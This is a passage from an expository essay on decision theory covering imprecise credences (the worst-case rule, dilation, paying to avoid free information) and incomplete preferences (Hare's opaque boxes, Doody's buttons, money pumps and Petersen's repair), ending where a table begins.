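The worst-case rule scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the agent's set of probability functions, then picks the option with the highest score. An agent who follows it can predict her later choices, so she escapes Elga's argument, but those predictions can also lead her to pay someone to withhold free information.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates the rule with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. These are three of his six options:

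| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Hedged bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The worst-case rule picks the sure payment. E-admissibility rules it out, because the bet on tails is better than the sure payment if the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the hedged bet is better if that chance is above 35%.

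The rule appeals to an agent with little evidence because it guarantees her a minimum expected payoff. Her expected payoff is 2.35 wherever in the range the chance of heads lies, and no other option guarantees as much. Troffaes compares the choice to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability that is worst for the agent. The worst-case rule is her best strategy in such a game. If she knows nothing about the coin, the rule ranks the options only by their worst outcomes.

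### A fair coin and an unknown event

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of sight and offers the agent a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Let H be an event independent of the coin and about which she knows nothing, so her credence in H ranges from 0 to 1 across her set of probability functions. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = $1 on every function in the set, so she would take it.

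Before she decides, an informant offers to tell her for free whether "heads if and only if H" is true. Call this claim E, and let h be the probability that one of her functions gives to H. E is true if the coin landed heads and H happened, which has probability 0.5h, or if it landed tails and H did not happen, which has probability 0.5(1 − h). Together these make 0.5, so

P(heads | E) = 0.5h / 0.5 = h

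P(heads | not-E) = 0.5(1 − h) / 0.5 = 1 − h.

Since h can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens her credence in heads from exactly 0.5 to that whole range, an effect called dilation. The bet is worth 22h − 10 if she learned E and 12 − 22h if she learned not-E. In both cases its lowest value is −$10, so the worst-case rule requires her to refuse it.

Now suppose the informant offers to stay silent for $0.50. By backward induction, the agent sees that if she learns the answer, she will refuse the bet and get nothing. If she pays for silence, she will take the bet, which is worth $1 − $0.50 = $0.50 to her after the payment. So she pays, as she would at any price below $1.

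| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for silence, then bet | +$11.50 | −$10.50 | $0.50 |
| Learn for free, then bet anyway | +$12 | −$10 | $1 |
| Learn for free, then refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She would have been $0.50 better off in every state if she had taken the free information and bet anyway. The plan she carried out was therefore dominated, and the worst-case rule required every step of it.

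### Whether her credence should spread

Dilation looks more reasonable in a similar case from Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), which makes it harder to blame the way the agent updates her beliefs. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 1/2, because the urns hold an average of five black marbles each. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, she can no longer rely on that average, and the urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles.

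The same reasoning applies to the coin. Once she knows that E is true, she knows that heads is true if and only if H is, so she must have the same credence in both. Learning E gives her no evidence about H, since the probability of H given E is still h. If she kept her credence in heads at 0.5, she would also need a credence of exactly 0.5 in H, for which she has no evidence. Bradley and Steele therefore don't think dilation is a reason to abandon the usual method of updating, which applies the ordinary rule for conditional probability to each function in the set.

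This defends her new credence but does not justify paying to avoid it. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that agents with coherent imprecise credences defer, in a technical sense, to the opinions they would have after learning. He offers this deference as one way they value evidence, while accepting that they may sometimes pay to avoid evidence.

### Why an exact credence removes the problem

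The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a maximiser with exact credences. For example, if her credence in H is 0.8, learning E raises the value of the bet to 22 × 0.8 − 10 = $7.60, so she takes it. Learning not-E lowers the value to −$5.60, so she refuses. E and not-E are equally likely, so the information raises the value of the decision from $1 to $3.80. If her credence in H is exactly 0.5, she takes the bet whatever she learns, and the decision is still worth $1.

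Bradley and Steele explain the proof by comparing averages. Without the information, the agent must choose one act for all cases, so the best she can get is the highest average value of any act. With it, she can choose the best act for each answer, so she gets the average, across answers, of the best act's value. The second average is never lower than the first, and it is higher if some answer would give her reason to change her choice.

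The theorem assumes that she maximises expected utility, updates by the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and will still do both when she makes the later choice. It also assumes that the information is free in the strict sense that learning it changes neither the acts open to her nor the value of their outcomes. Someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* may reasonably refuse to hear who did it, because knowing would spoil the book. This is consistent with the theorem, since the information is not free in Good's sense. The theorem concerns expected value before she hears the answer, so a particular answer can still be bad news.

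Bradley and Steele picture the functions in the imprecise agent's set as members of a committee. Each member would welcome the informant's answer if she alone controlled the later choice. A member who is certain of H would then bet after learning E and refuse after learning not-E, so learning would be worth $6 to her. A member who is certain that H is false would do the reverse and also value learning at $6. But the committee makes the later choice, and if it follows the worst-case rule, it will refuse the bet after either answer. Knowing this, every member prefers to pay the informant not to answer.

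### Seidenfeld's argument

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that the trouble comes from violating independence. To apply his argument to the coin, suppose the agent already holds the bet. If she hears the informant's answer, she may give up the bet if E is true but must keep it if E is false. She would give it up after learning E, because its lowest value would then be −$10, so she would keep the bet only if E is false. Before she hears the answer, this plan is worth 0.5 × (12 − 22h), which could be as low as −$5. If she stays uninformed, she can keep the bet, which is worth exactly $1. She would therefore pay up to $6 to avoid learning whether E is true.

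Once she knows that E is true, she prefers no bet to the bet. Before she knows, she prefers holding the bet whether or not E is true to holding it only if E is false. The two plans differ only in what she holds if E is true, so the reversal violates independence. Seidenfeld's argument applies to any rule that ranks all options and allows this kind of reversal. An agent who follows such a rule and looks ahead will pay to avoid some free information.

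Troffaes reports that Seidenfeld (2004) compared the worst-case rule with E-admissibility over series of choices and argued against the worst-case rule. After either answer, E-admissibility permits both betting and refusing, so the agent cannot predict which she will do. Under the probability function that gives H probability 1, learning the answer could be worth −$5, $0, $1 or $6, depending on whether she bets after each answer, while paying to avoid it is worth $0.50. Bradley and Steele find that both E-admissibility and maximality permit her either to learn the answer or to pay to avoid it.

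They also prove that maximality, when the agent looks ahead in this way, always permits learning free information, and note that the same holds for E-admissibility. For any function in the set, the rule permits the later choices that maximise expected utility under that function. By Good's theorem, learning and then making those choices has at least as much expected utility under that function as not learning. They conclude that the principle "never pay to avoid free information" is too strong, and replace it with a weaker one, that avoiding free information must never be the only permitted option when learning is available. The permissive rules satisfy this weaker principle, but the worst-case rule does not.

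An agent who follows a permissive rule can still pay the $0.50 and bet, even though that plan is dominated. If she declined whatever she did not positively prefer, she would not pay, but she would then learn the answer, decline the bet and end with nothing. No other plan does better than that in every state, but learning the answer and then betting has an expected value $1 higher on every probability function in her set.

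### Ellsberg's urn and the case against caution

Economists have discussed the worst-case rule mainly to explain an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. In one version, an urn contains 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $10 on black than on red, but would rather win it on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, since the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule does support both, because a bet on black is worth $3.33 while a bet on red could be worth nothing, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $6.67 while one on "black or yellow" could be worth as little as $3.33.

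Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that these preferences look reasonable only until the agent has to make a series of choices. They borrow a test that counts a choice as rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained it to her. Suppose she can bet on "black or yellow" for nothing. For a small fee, she can instead win on yellow and, if the ball is not yellow, choose then between black and red. She pays, planning to choose red. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, black has a probability of at least 1/3 while red might have none. Under the worst-case rule she therefore chooses black, which leaves her with "black or yellow" minus the fee.

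If she looks ahead, she avoids this loss but may then pay to remain ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the defence that she is only committing herself, as a player in a game might, or a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. They argue that the player wants to influence an opponent, and that the smoker's craving has a physical cause he cannot reason away. The agent's problem comes from how she represents uncertainty, which she is free to change once she sees where it leads.

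Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replies that rejecting free information reflects a basic trade-off that arises naturally when probabilities are unclear. In the coin case, silence is worth paying for because it ensures that the agent will take a bet she now favours. This explains why she pays, but not why she should follow a rule that puts her in this position. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism is most convincing against the rule itself. An agent who knows nothing about H cannot acquire an exact credence just because she loses money without one, but her evidence does not require her to judge every option by its worst case. They set aside theories of incomplete preference, so their criticism does not extend to the permissive rules.

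In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with them that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's preferences are rational. He proposes that an agent with unclear probabilities should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid unclear probabilities as such. He argues that such choices legitimately depend on context and so violate standard consistency conditions.

### Keeping to the original plan

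The agent could also resolve in advance to bet regardless of the answer, and then learn it for free. Evaluated as a whole, this plan has a lowest expected value of $1, which is higher than that of paying not to learn the answer. Resolute choice would therefore save her the fee.

But once she knows the answer, an agent following the worst-case rule prefers to refuse the bet, so Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies fully. An agent who follows E-admissibility would have no such preference to override.

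Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that an agent who keeps to her plans may let money she has already spent affect her choices. Suppose that before learning whether Ellsberg's ball is yellow, she can pay $3 to raise her prize on yellow from $0 to $10. If the ball is not yellow, she then chooses between black and red for a prize of $10. The best plan is to pay and choose red, which is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67. If the price is $4, the best plan is not to pay and to choose black, which is worth $3.33. So once she learns the ball is not yellow, she chooses red if she has paid and black if she has not, although the prizes and her information about the ball are the same.

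Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed adjusting the agent's beliefs so that she still wants to carry out her plan. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe it, she discards the probability functions that would make her abandon the plan. In the coin case, she would have to discard every value of h below 5/11 after learning E, and every value above 6/11 after learning not-E. Learning E would then make her more confident of H, and learning not-E less confident, although neither E nor not-E is evidence about H. Elga's objection to narrowing one's credences by acting applies here too.

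### What the floor guarantees

In a single choice, the worst-case rule guarantees the agent the highest minimum expected value that any available option offers, provided her set of probabilities includes the right one. This minimum does not limit her actual losses, so if she pays to avoid the information and bets, she will lose $10.50 if the coin landed tails.

Over a series of choices, following the rule may not secure even the highest minimum expected value. The agent recalculates the minimum each time her credences change, and the choice that then looks safest can undo a plan that was safer by her earlier credences. With the informant, she accepts an expected value of $0.50 when a plan worth $1 on every function was available. If he tells her the answer before she can pay him not to, she refuses the bet and gets nothing.

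## Two closed boxes and an extra dollar: incomplete preferences in a single choice

The agents who faced Elga's bets and the informant's offer could rank every outcome but had no exact probability for H. An agent can instead know the exact chance of each outcome but be unable to rank the outcomes.

### A gap that ten cents does not close

Suppose someone is choosing between bowling and a picnic, and prefers neither. She then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. She would rather pay the old fare, but the increase does not make her prefer bowling. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give this example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, along with a graver one. A flood threatens a man's mother and an avalanche threatens his father, and he can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not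 of avalanche victims. If his mother died, he would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer does not make him prefer to save his father.

The first agent has a preferential gap between bowling and the picnic, which no assignment of single numbers to outcomes can represent. She prefers the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one, so it needs a higher number. But she has no preference between bowling and either picnic, so bowling needs the same number as each of them. The two picnics would then have equal numbers, which contradicts her preference. Expected utility theory needs a number for every outcome, so it yields no recommendation for her.

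A set of utility functions can represent the gap in her preferences. One function might assign 10 to bowling, 8 to the cheaper picnic and 7.9 to the more expensive one, while another assigns them 10, 12 and 11.9. She prefers one outcome to another if every function in the set ranks it higher, and she has a gap where the functions disagree. Each function fills her gaps in one consistent way and keeps her existing preferences.

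Such a set of rankings can also represent an adviser's limited knowledge of a client. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that collect every ranking consistent with what the adviser knows. Those rankings may disagree only because the adviser knows too little. The client may have a complete ranking that more questions would reveal, whereas an agent with a true gap in its preferences has none.

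The dispute is about gambles. When the agent knows what each option will bring, the set clearly determines which ones she may choose. If all three outings are available, she may go bowling or take the cheaper picnic, but not the more expensive one.

### What the coin hides

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised the problem with a case that other philosophers have since adapted. In Doody's version, from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the prizes are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. The agent has a preferential gap between them. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left box. The agent knows all this but cannot see inside the boxes. She may take only one.

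| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Skiing + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Right box | Beach | Skiing |

The left box gives her a half chance of skiing plus a dollar and a half chance of the beach plus a dollar. The right box gives her the same chances of the same holidays without the dollar. The left box therefore stochastically dominates the right. It also passes Russell's stricter test, which compares the chances of getting an outcome in various sets. Any set that contains a holiday and everything at least as good also contains that holiday plus a dollar, so the left box has at least as high a chance of giving her an outcome in that set.

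However, the agent does not prefer the left box's contents in either state. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between skiing plus a dollar and the beach, and the dollar is too little to make her prefer skiing. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the beach plus a dollar and skiing, and again she has no preference. The left box does not statewise dominate the right, because its contents are not at least as good, by her preferences, in either state.

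An option can be stochastically dominated without doing worse in any state only if the agent has a preferential gap. If she can rank all the outcomes, an option that does no worse than another in any state does at least as well in every state. It then has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, so the other option cannot stochastically dominate it.

Maximality rules out the right box only if the agent prefers the left one. It does not settle whether she must have that preference, so it does not decide between the boxes.

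### Hare's case for the dollar

Hare argues that the agent has a reason to take the left box, because she will get a dollar, and is aware of no reason to take the right box instead. He thinks it is irrational for her to do something she has no reason to do when she has a reason to do something else.

He also compares the case with a game that has only one box. A coin decides which holiday goes into it, and the agent may take the box with or without an extra dollar. She must obviously take the dollar. Her two options in this game offer the same chances as the left and right boxes. If chances alone determine what she may do, she must also take the left box.

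Hare turned this idea into a theory he calls prospectism. It permits an option if and only if the option has the highest expected utility on at least one utility function in the agent's set, much as E-admissibility does with probability functions. Let a and b be the utilities of the two holidays on one of the functions, and let d be what a dollar adds to either. Then

EU(left) = ½(a + d) + ½(b + d) = ½(a + b) + d

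EU(right) = ½b + ½a = ½(a + b).

The left box is worth d more on every function, so prospectism forbids the right one.

Hare also develops a theory for the opposing view. Under deferentialism, an agent may adopt the attitude she would have if she knew all the facts. If she had looked into both boxes, she would have no preference, so she may take either. According to a review of his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare calls the choice between the theories "a difficult, open problem" but favours prospectism.

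The book applies the theory to rescues. A rower can reach one stranded person in three hours or another in two and a half, but doesn't know who is where. Prospectism requires her to take the shorter route because it improves everyone's prospects. She must therefore choose as she would if both routes led to the same person and the other were beyond her reach. The reviewer thinks this equivalence may count against the theory, because the two people's interests conflict only in the original case. Hare can answer that the shorter route is better for each of them as far as anyone can tell, though one will die because the rower took it.

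### The permission to take either box

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an agent may take an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition. In the one-box game, refusing the dollar does not, because the agent gets the same holiday either way and always prefers it with the dollar. They conclude that a rational agent can treat the two games differently even though the chances are the same.

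They reply to Hare's argument about reasons with another pair of boxes. Someone who has lost all his clothes in a fire can have a voucher for a shop selling suits or one for a shop selling casual clothes. He has a preferential gap between the two. A coin toss decides which voucher goes into which box. The left box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, a charity has added a suit to each box.

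| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Suit-shop voucher + suit + $1 | Casual voucher + $1 |
| Right box | Casual voucher + suit | Suit-shop voucher |

He would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to any outcome that includes the suit-shop voucher, because he would then have clothes for both work and home. Each box offers a half chance of each voucher and a half chance of a suit, but only the left box adds a dollar. Counting the contents separately, as Hare counts the dollar, favours the left box. But only the right box can give him both the casual voucher and a suit, so he should take that one.

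The example shows that an agent cannot always add up the values of an outcome's parts. It is a weaker objection to prospectism, which assigns utilities to whole outcomes and can also favour the right box here. It doesn't affect Hare's original case if a dollar is worth as much with skiing as with the beach, because the parts then don't interact.

Their reply to the one-box comparison is stronger. Suppose a die roll decides which voucher goes in the single box, and skiing is much less likely than the beach. The agent must still take the dollar. In the corresponding two-box game, where the left box is likely to hold the beach voucher and the right box the skiing voucher, prospectism permits either box. A very small change in the odds can remove the requirement to take the left box. If skiing is worth $100 more than the beach on some of her utility functions, and the right box has a 51% chance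 of containing it, then on those functions the better chance of skiing is worth $2, which is more than the extra dollar.

A prospectist can explain the difference, since at 51% the right box has an advantage it lacks at 50%. But Bales and colleagues are right that the verdict on the single box does not depend on the odds. Statewise dominance is enough to explain that verdict, so the verdict gives little support to the claim that only chances matter.

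### Deferring to a better-informed self

The permission to take either box also needs a defence, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, find the usual ones weak. One appeals to deference, the idea that the agent may adopt an attitude she knows she would have if she were better informed. Suppose one ticket brings skiing plus a dollar on heads and skiing alone on tails, and another ticket reverses the two. The agent knows that she will prefer one ticket to the other once she sees the coin, yet she should be indifferent between them now. She therefore cannot adopt every attitude she knows her better-informed self would have, and defenders of deference must explain why she may adopt a lack of preference in particular.

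One possible explanation is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they bring, and the left box cannot bring the agent an outcome she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued along these lines in 2014. Francis and Gustafsson reply, using an example with three equally likely states, that if the agent ignores states in which she has no preference, she will end up with cyclic preferences.

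| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Skiing + $1 | Beach | Skiing |
| G2 | Skiing | Skiing + $1 | Beach |
| G3 | Beach | Skiing | Skiing + $1 |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and she has a gap between them in the other two states. If we ignore those two states, she prefers G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, she prefers G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so her preferences form a cycle. This refutes the principle that she must prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse. It doesn't refute the claim that she may take either box, because that claim doesn't require her to prefer anything. But its defenders need to explain why we should ignore gaps when deciding whether she may take the right box, but not when deciding what she prefers.

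Francis and Gustafsson would have her consider the things she cares about within each outcome. In their version, the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and one as a poet, which is more fulfilling. The first gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second swaps the careers and adds a dollar of salary. The gambles tie on fulfilment, because each is better by the same amount on one side of the coin, but the second is a dollar better on money. On their account, then, a concern for outcomes supports taking the dollar. The argument assumes that she can weigh each concern separately across the two states, which the man who lost his clothes could not do.

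### Doody's two buttons

Doody calls the principle behind the permission Never Worse. Under this principle, rationality does not require an agent to prefer one option to another that never does worse. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible theory that follows Never Worse and allows gaps in preference must violate transitivity.

Doody derives a conflict using only comparisons between gambles whose outcomes the agent can rank in every state. If the amount by which one gamble might do better, weighted by probability, equals the amount by which the other might, she should be indifferent between them. Assuming that two gambles with the same chances are always equally good would make a conflict easy to derive, but a defender of Never Worse would reject that assumption because it ignores which outcome goes with which state.

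He imagines two buttons. If the agent pushes button A, she wins the skiing holiday on heads, and if she does not, she wins it on tails. If she pushes button B, she wins the beach holiday on tails, and if she does not, she wins it on heads.

| Buttons pushed | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Beach | Skiing |
| Only A | Skiing and beach | Nothing |
| Both | Skiing | Beach |

If she pushes only A instead of neither button, she gains the skiing holiday on heads and loses it on tails. The coin is fair, so she should be indifferent. If she pushes B as well, she loses the beach holiday on heads and gains it on tails, so she should again be indifferent. Neither comparison requires her to rank skiing against the beach. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between pushing neither button and pushing both. If pushing both also earned her a dollar, she should prefer it. But pushing both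 would then give her exactly what is in the left box, and pushing neither gives her what is in the right box. She must therefore prefer the left box, contrary to Never Worse.

The argument also works with strict preferences. If pushing only A came with 50 cents, she should prefer it to pushing neither, and she should prefer pushing both with a dollar to pushing only A with 50 cents. A defender of Never Worse who accepts these two preferences but denies that she must prefer the left box rejects transitivity in its most basic form.

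The most questionable step involves the outcome in which she gets both holidays. The sums balance only if skiing is worth as much to someone who already has a beach holiday as to someone with no holiday. Doody states this assumption, which is reasonable for two holidays taken months apart but not for two careers.

### Apples, oranges and poison

Francis and Gustafsson reach the same conclusion without combining the prizes. Let the prizes be an apple and an orange, and add a third outcome, poison, that is worse than both in every respect. They assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, it does not matter which goes with heads and which with tails. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, by which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore states in which both have the same outcome.

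| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

The states are equally likely. Each gamble is the one above it with the poison and one fruit swapped, so the agent should be indifferent at each step. By transitivity she is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both bring poison in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She is then choosing between an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, or the reverse. She should be indifferent between these even if she has a preferential gap between apples and oranges. Adding a dollar to one of them therefore makes it better.

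The argument will not persuade someone who has already answered Doody by rejecting transitivity. But it makes rejecting transitivity harder to avoid, because it applies even to prizes that nobody could have at the same time. One could instead reject the sure-thing principle, which conflicts with the preferences Allais found, but that objection has nothing to do with incomplete preferences.

### The price of taking the dollar

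Doody thinks prospectism has a problem too. Suppose the left box contains $20 instead of a dollar. The agent can pay $2.50 for the left box or roll a die. If she rolls a 1, she gets the right box, and if she rolls any other number, she gets the left box for free.

| Option | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the left box | Skiing + $17.50 | Skiing + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
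| Let the die decide | Beach | Skiing + $20 | Skiing | Beach + $20 |

Both options give her an even chance of each holiday. Paying adds $17.50, and the die adds an average of 5/6 × $20, or about $16.67, so prospectism requires her to pay. Yet there is a five in six chance that the die would have given her the same holiday and $2.50 more. Otherwise, it would have given her the other holiday, which she likes no less than the one she paid for plus $17.50.

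A prospectist could describe the fee as insurance, because it removes a one-in-six chance of missing $20. This is sensible if it doesn't matter that a roll of 1 also switches the holidays. Someone who compares the options state by state will say it does matter, because the switch turns what would have been a clear loss into a gap in preference.

Doody proves that defenders of Never Worse cannot keep transitivity even by retreating to a weaker principle, on which the agent need not prefer an option to one that is never worse and probably better. By the button argument, the left box with $17.50 is better than the right box with $17, which is better than the right box with a five in six chance of $20.25, worth about $16.88 on average. A longer version of the button argument shows that this last option is better than letting the die decide. Transitivity then requires the agent to pay the fee.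 Doody thinks the most promising ways out are to reject the weaker principle, as prospectists must, or to reject transitivity, as he thinks their opponents should. Rejecting transitivity exposes the opponents to the money pump against intransitive preferences, which he regards as more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) presents another puzzle for incomplete preferences and asks whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete. He also studies Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. This principle is compatible with taking the dollar, because she prefers skiing plus a dollar to skiing. But he proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are sufficiently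 incomplete, and he develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with an even chance of a job paying $100,000 with 55 days or one paying $200,000 with 5. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values pay and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the certain job. She might prefer it even though she has a gap between it and each of the other two jobs.

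An agent with complete preferences would avoid the dispute, because the left box is worth a dollar more than the right on any single utility function. But she would need to know, to the nearest cent, how much skiing was worth to her compared with the beach.

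## Trading down by permissible steps: incomplete preferences over time

In the puzzle of the two boxes, the agent could miss a dollar because she did not know which box held which holiday. If she makes two choices instead of one, the same preferential gap can cost her a dollar even though nothing is hidden from her.

Suppose she holds a voucher for the skiing holiday (A). A trader offers to swap it for a voucher for the beach holiday (B). If she accepts, he will offer to swap it back for a one-dollar fee, which would leave her with the skiing holiday minus a dollar (A−). She prefers A to A−, and she has a gap between B and each of them. She knows from the start what the trader will offer.

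| Plan | What she ends with |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A (skiing) |
| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | B (beach) |
| Accept both swaps | A− (skiing minus $1) |

If she considers each offer on its own, maximality permits her to swap A for B, because she does not prefer A to B, and then B for A−, because she does not prefer B to A−. Accepting both offers is a dominated plan, since it leaves her with A− when she could have kept A. But maximality does not require this loss, because she could have refused either offer without acting against a preference.

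An exact tie would not expose her in this way, because the fee would break it and she would refuse the second swap.

If her preferences have a gap, her losses can add up. Suppose the trader returns every day and offers to swap her voucher for the other, charging a dollar only when she gives up the beach for skiing. If she tosses a coin each time, she swaps on half the days and pays for every second swap, so she loses a dollar every four days on average. These losses don't close the gap, because the dollars are gone whichever voucher she holds.

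### Gustafsson's case against the first swap

Gustafsson wants to show that the gap itself is irrational, so he needs a series of offers in which the agent cannot avoid losing. He starts by asking which of the two swaps was the mistake. He argues that if her beliefs and preferences are in order and the series as a whole is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too. Otherwise she would at no point have done anything wrong, and a ban on the whole series could not guide her, because she can make only one choice at a time.

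He does not think the second swap can be the mistake. By then she can no longer have A, so its loss is a sunk cost, and she does not prefer B to A−. This relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the options an agent may rationally take at any point depend only on what she can still reach. That leaves the first swap, which is also the one she has reason to regret, since she gave up A and ended with A−, which she likes less.

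He then extends the verdict to an agent who accepts the first swap and keeps the beach voucher. Whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what she actually does. So if the first swap is irrational when the second follows, it is also irrational when the second does not. From this he derives a rule of precaution, which requires an agent to take a sure option if refusing it would leave her to choose between a worse version of that option and something she does not prefer to it.

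Precaution protects her from the trader's two swaps, because she keeps A. But it also lets Gustafsson construct a forcing money pump. She again starts with the skiing voucher and gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing all four leaves her with A.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she might end with if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing − $1 | Skiing − $2, or the beach |
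| 2 | Skiing − $2 | The beach |
| 3 | The beach | Skiing, or the beach − $1 |
| 4 | The beach − $1 | Skiing |

The last column comes from backward induction. At offer 4 she has a gap, so she might accept or refuse. At offer 3, accepting gives her the beach for certain, while refusing might leave her with the beach minus $1 and cannot get her anything she prefers to the beach. Under Precaution, she therefore accepts. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between skiing minus $2 and the beach, and she has a gap between them. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with skiing minus $2 and cannot get her anything she prefers to skiing minus $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept her voucher for free by refusing every offer.

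Foresight helped the academic with cyclic preferences escape the dean's first series of swaps, but here it causes the agent to pay. A short-sighted agent would refuse offer 1, because she prefers skiing to skiing minus a dollar. She might still accept the beach minus a dollar at offer 4, after turning down the beach at offer 3, but she wouldn't have to.

The series works only if the gap remains after a small loss on either side. If taking a dollar from the skiing prize left the gap in place but taking a dollar from the beach prize removed it, she would refuse offer 4 and the reasoning would fail. Gustafsson argues that the difficulty of comparing the two prizes should affect both sides alike, which seems reasonable for holidays.

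Precaution is harder to accept when the agent knows what she will do. Suppose she always keeps what she has when she has no preference, except that she makes the first swap because she is curious about the beach, and she is certain she will refuse the second. She sees no danger in the first swap, but Gustafsson's proof still rules it out because the proof makes no assumptions about her beliefs. He suggests that people who find this odd may think it would be irrational for her to break her tie-breaking rule later. That view contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, so much of his case depends on that principle.

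### The improvement she never reaches

An agent can easily avoid the trader's fee by giving up what she holds only for something she strictly prefers. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once suggested this policy for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent would refuse the first swap and keep A, since she does not prefer the beach to skiing.

The policy fails when the trader's offers are reversed. Suppose the trader again offers to swap A, the skiing holiday, for B, the beach holiday, but will then swap B for A+, the skiing holiday plus a dollar. She prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. She refuses the first swap as before, so she never hears the second offer and ends with A. If she had accepted both, she would have had A+.

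No one has taken anything from her, but keeping A is still a dominated plan. She made the same kind of mistake as an agent who turns down both of Elga's bets because neither bet, taken alone, looks better than nothing. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, separates two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Opportunism is more demanding, and an agent that always keeps what it has can fail to be opportunistic without ever being exploited.

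### Looking ahead and looking back

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a fix for both cases. The agent must never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She must also look ahead and avoid any plan if she prefers the result of another available plan.

In the first case, she may keep A or swap it for B. If she swaps, she has turned down A, so she must not then take A−, although she has no preference between A− and B. In the mirror case, she must accept the first swap, because keeping A is worse than the plan that leads to A+. Once she holds B, she may keep it or take A+. She never has to choose something she likes less than an available alternative.

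The same repair works for Gustafsson's four offers. If the agent reaches offer 4, she has already turned down the beach, so she may not accept the beach minus a dollar and must keep skiing. At offer 3, she may either take the beach or refuse it and keep skiing. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead to skiing or the beach. She prefers skiing to skiing minus a dollar, and the beach is not worse than skiing minus a dollar, so even a cautious agent should refuse to pay.

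The agent must look back in another of Gustafsson's examples, which resembles Sud's game show. She first chooses between two routes. One leads to a choice between skiing minus a dollar and the beach, and the other to a choice between skiing and the beach minus a dollar. Whichever route she takes, she may end up with a worse version of something she could have had on the other. Under the repair, she counts every option she could have reached by the other route as one she turned down, so she takes the beach on the first route and skiing on the second.

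### What Petersen proves

Petersen generalises the repair into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first rules out any plan if she prefers another that is still available, and any plan she considers exactly as good as one she has ruled out. From the remaining plans, she then rules out those that were worse than a plan available to her earlier.

The second part only breaks ties among plans that are already acceptable, so following the rule never requires her to act against a preference. A blunt ban on choosing anything worse than what she has turned down sometimes would. Suppose she has swapped skiing for the beach, the beach hotel burns down, and the trader offers her skiing minus a dollar for her now worthless voucher. She prefers this to staying at home, and the rule lets her accept, but the ban would make her refuse.

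Petersen's results depend on how the agent handles a series of choices.

| How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
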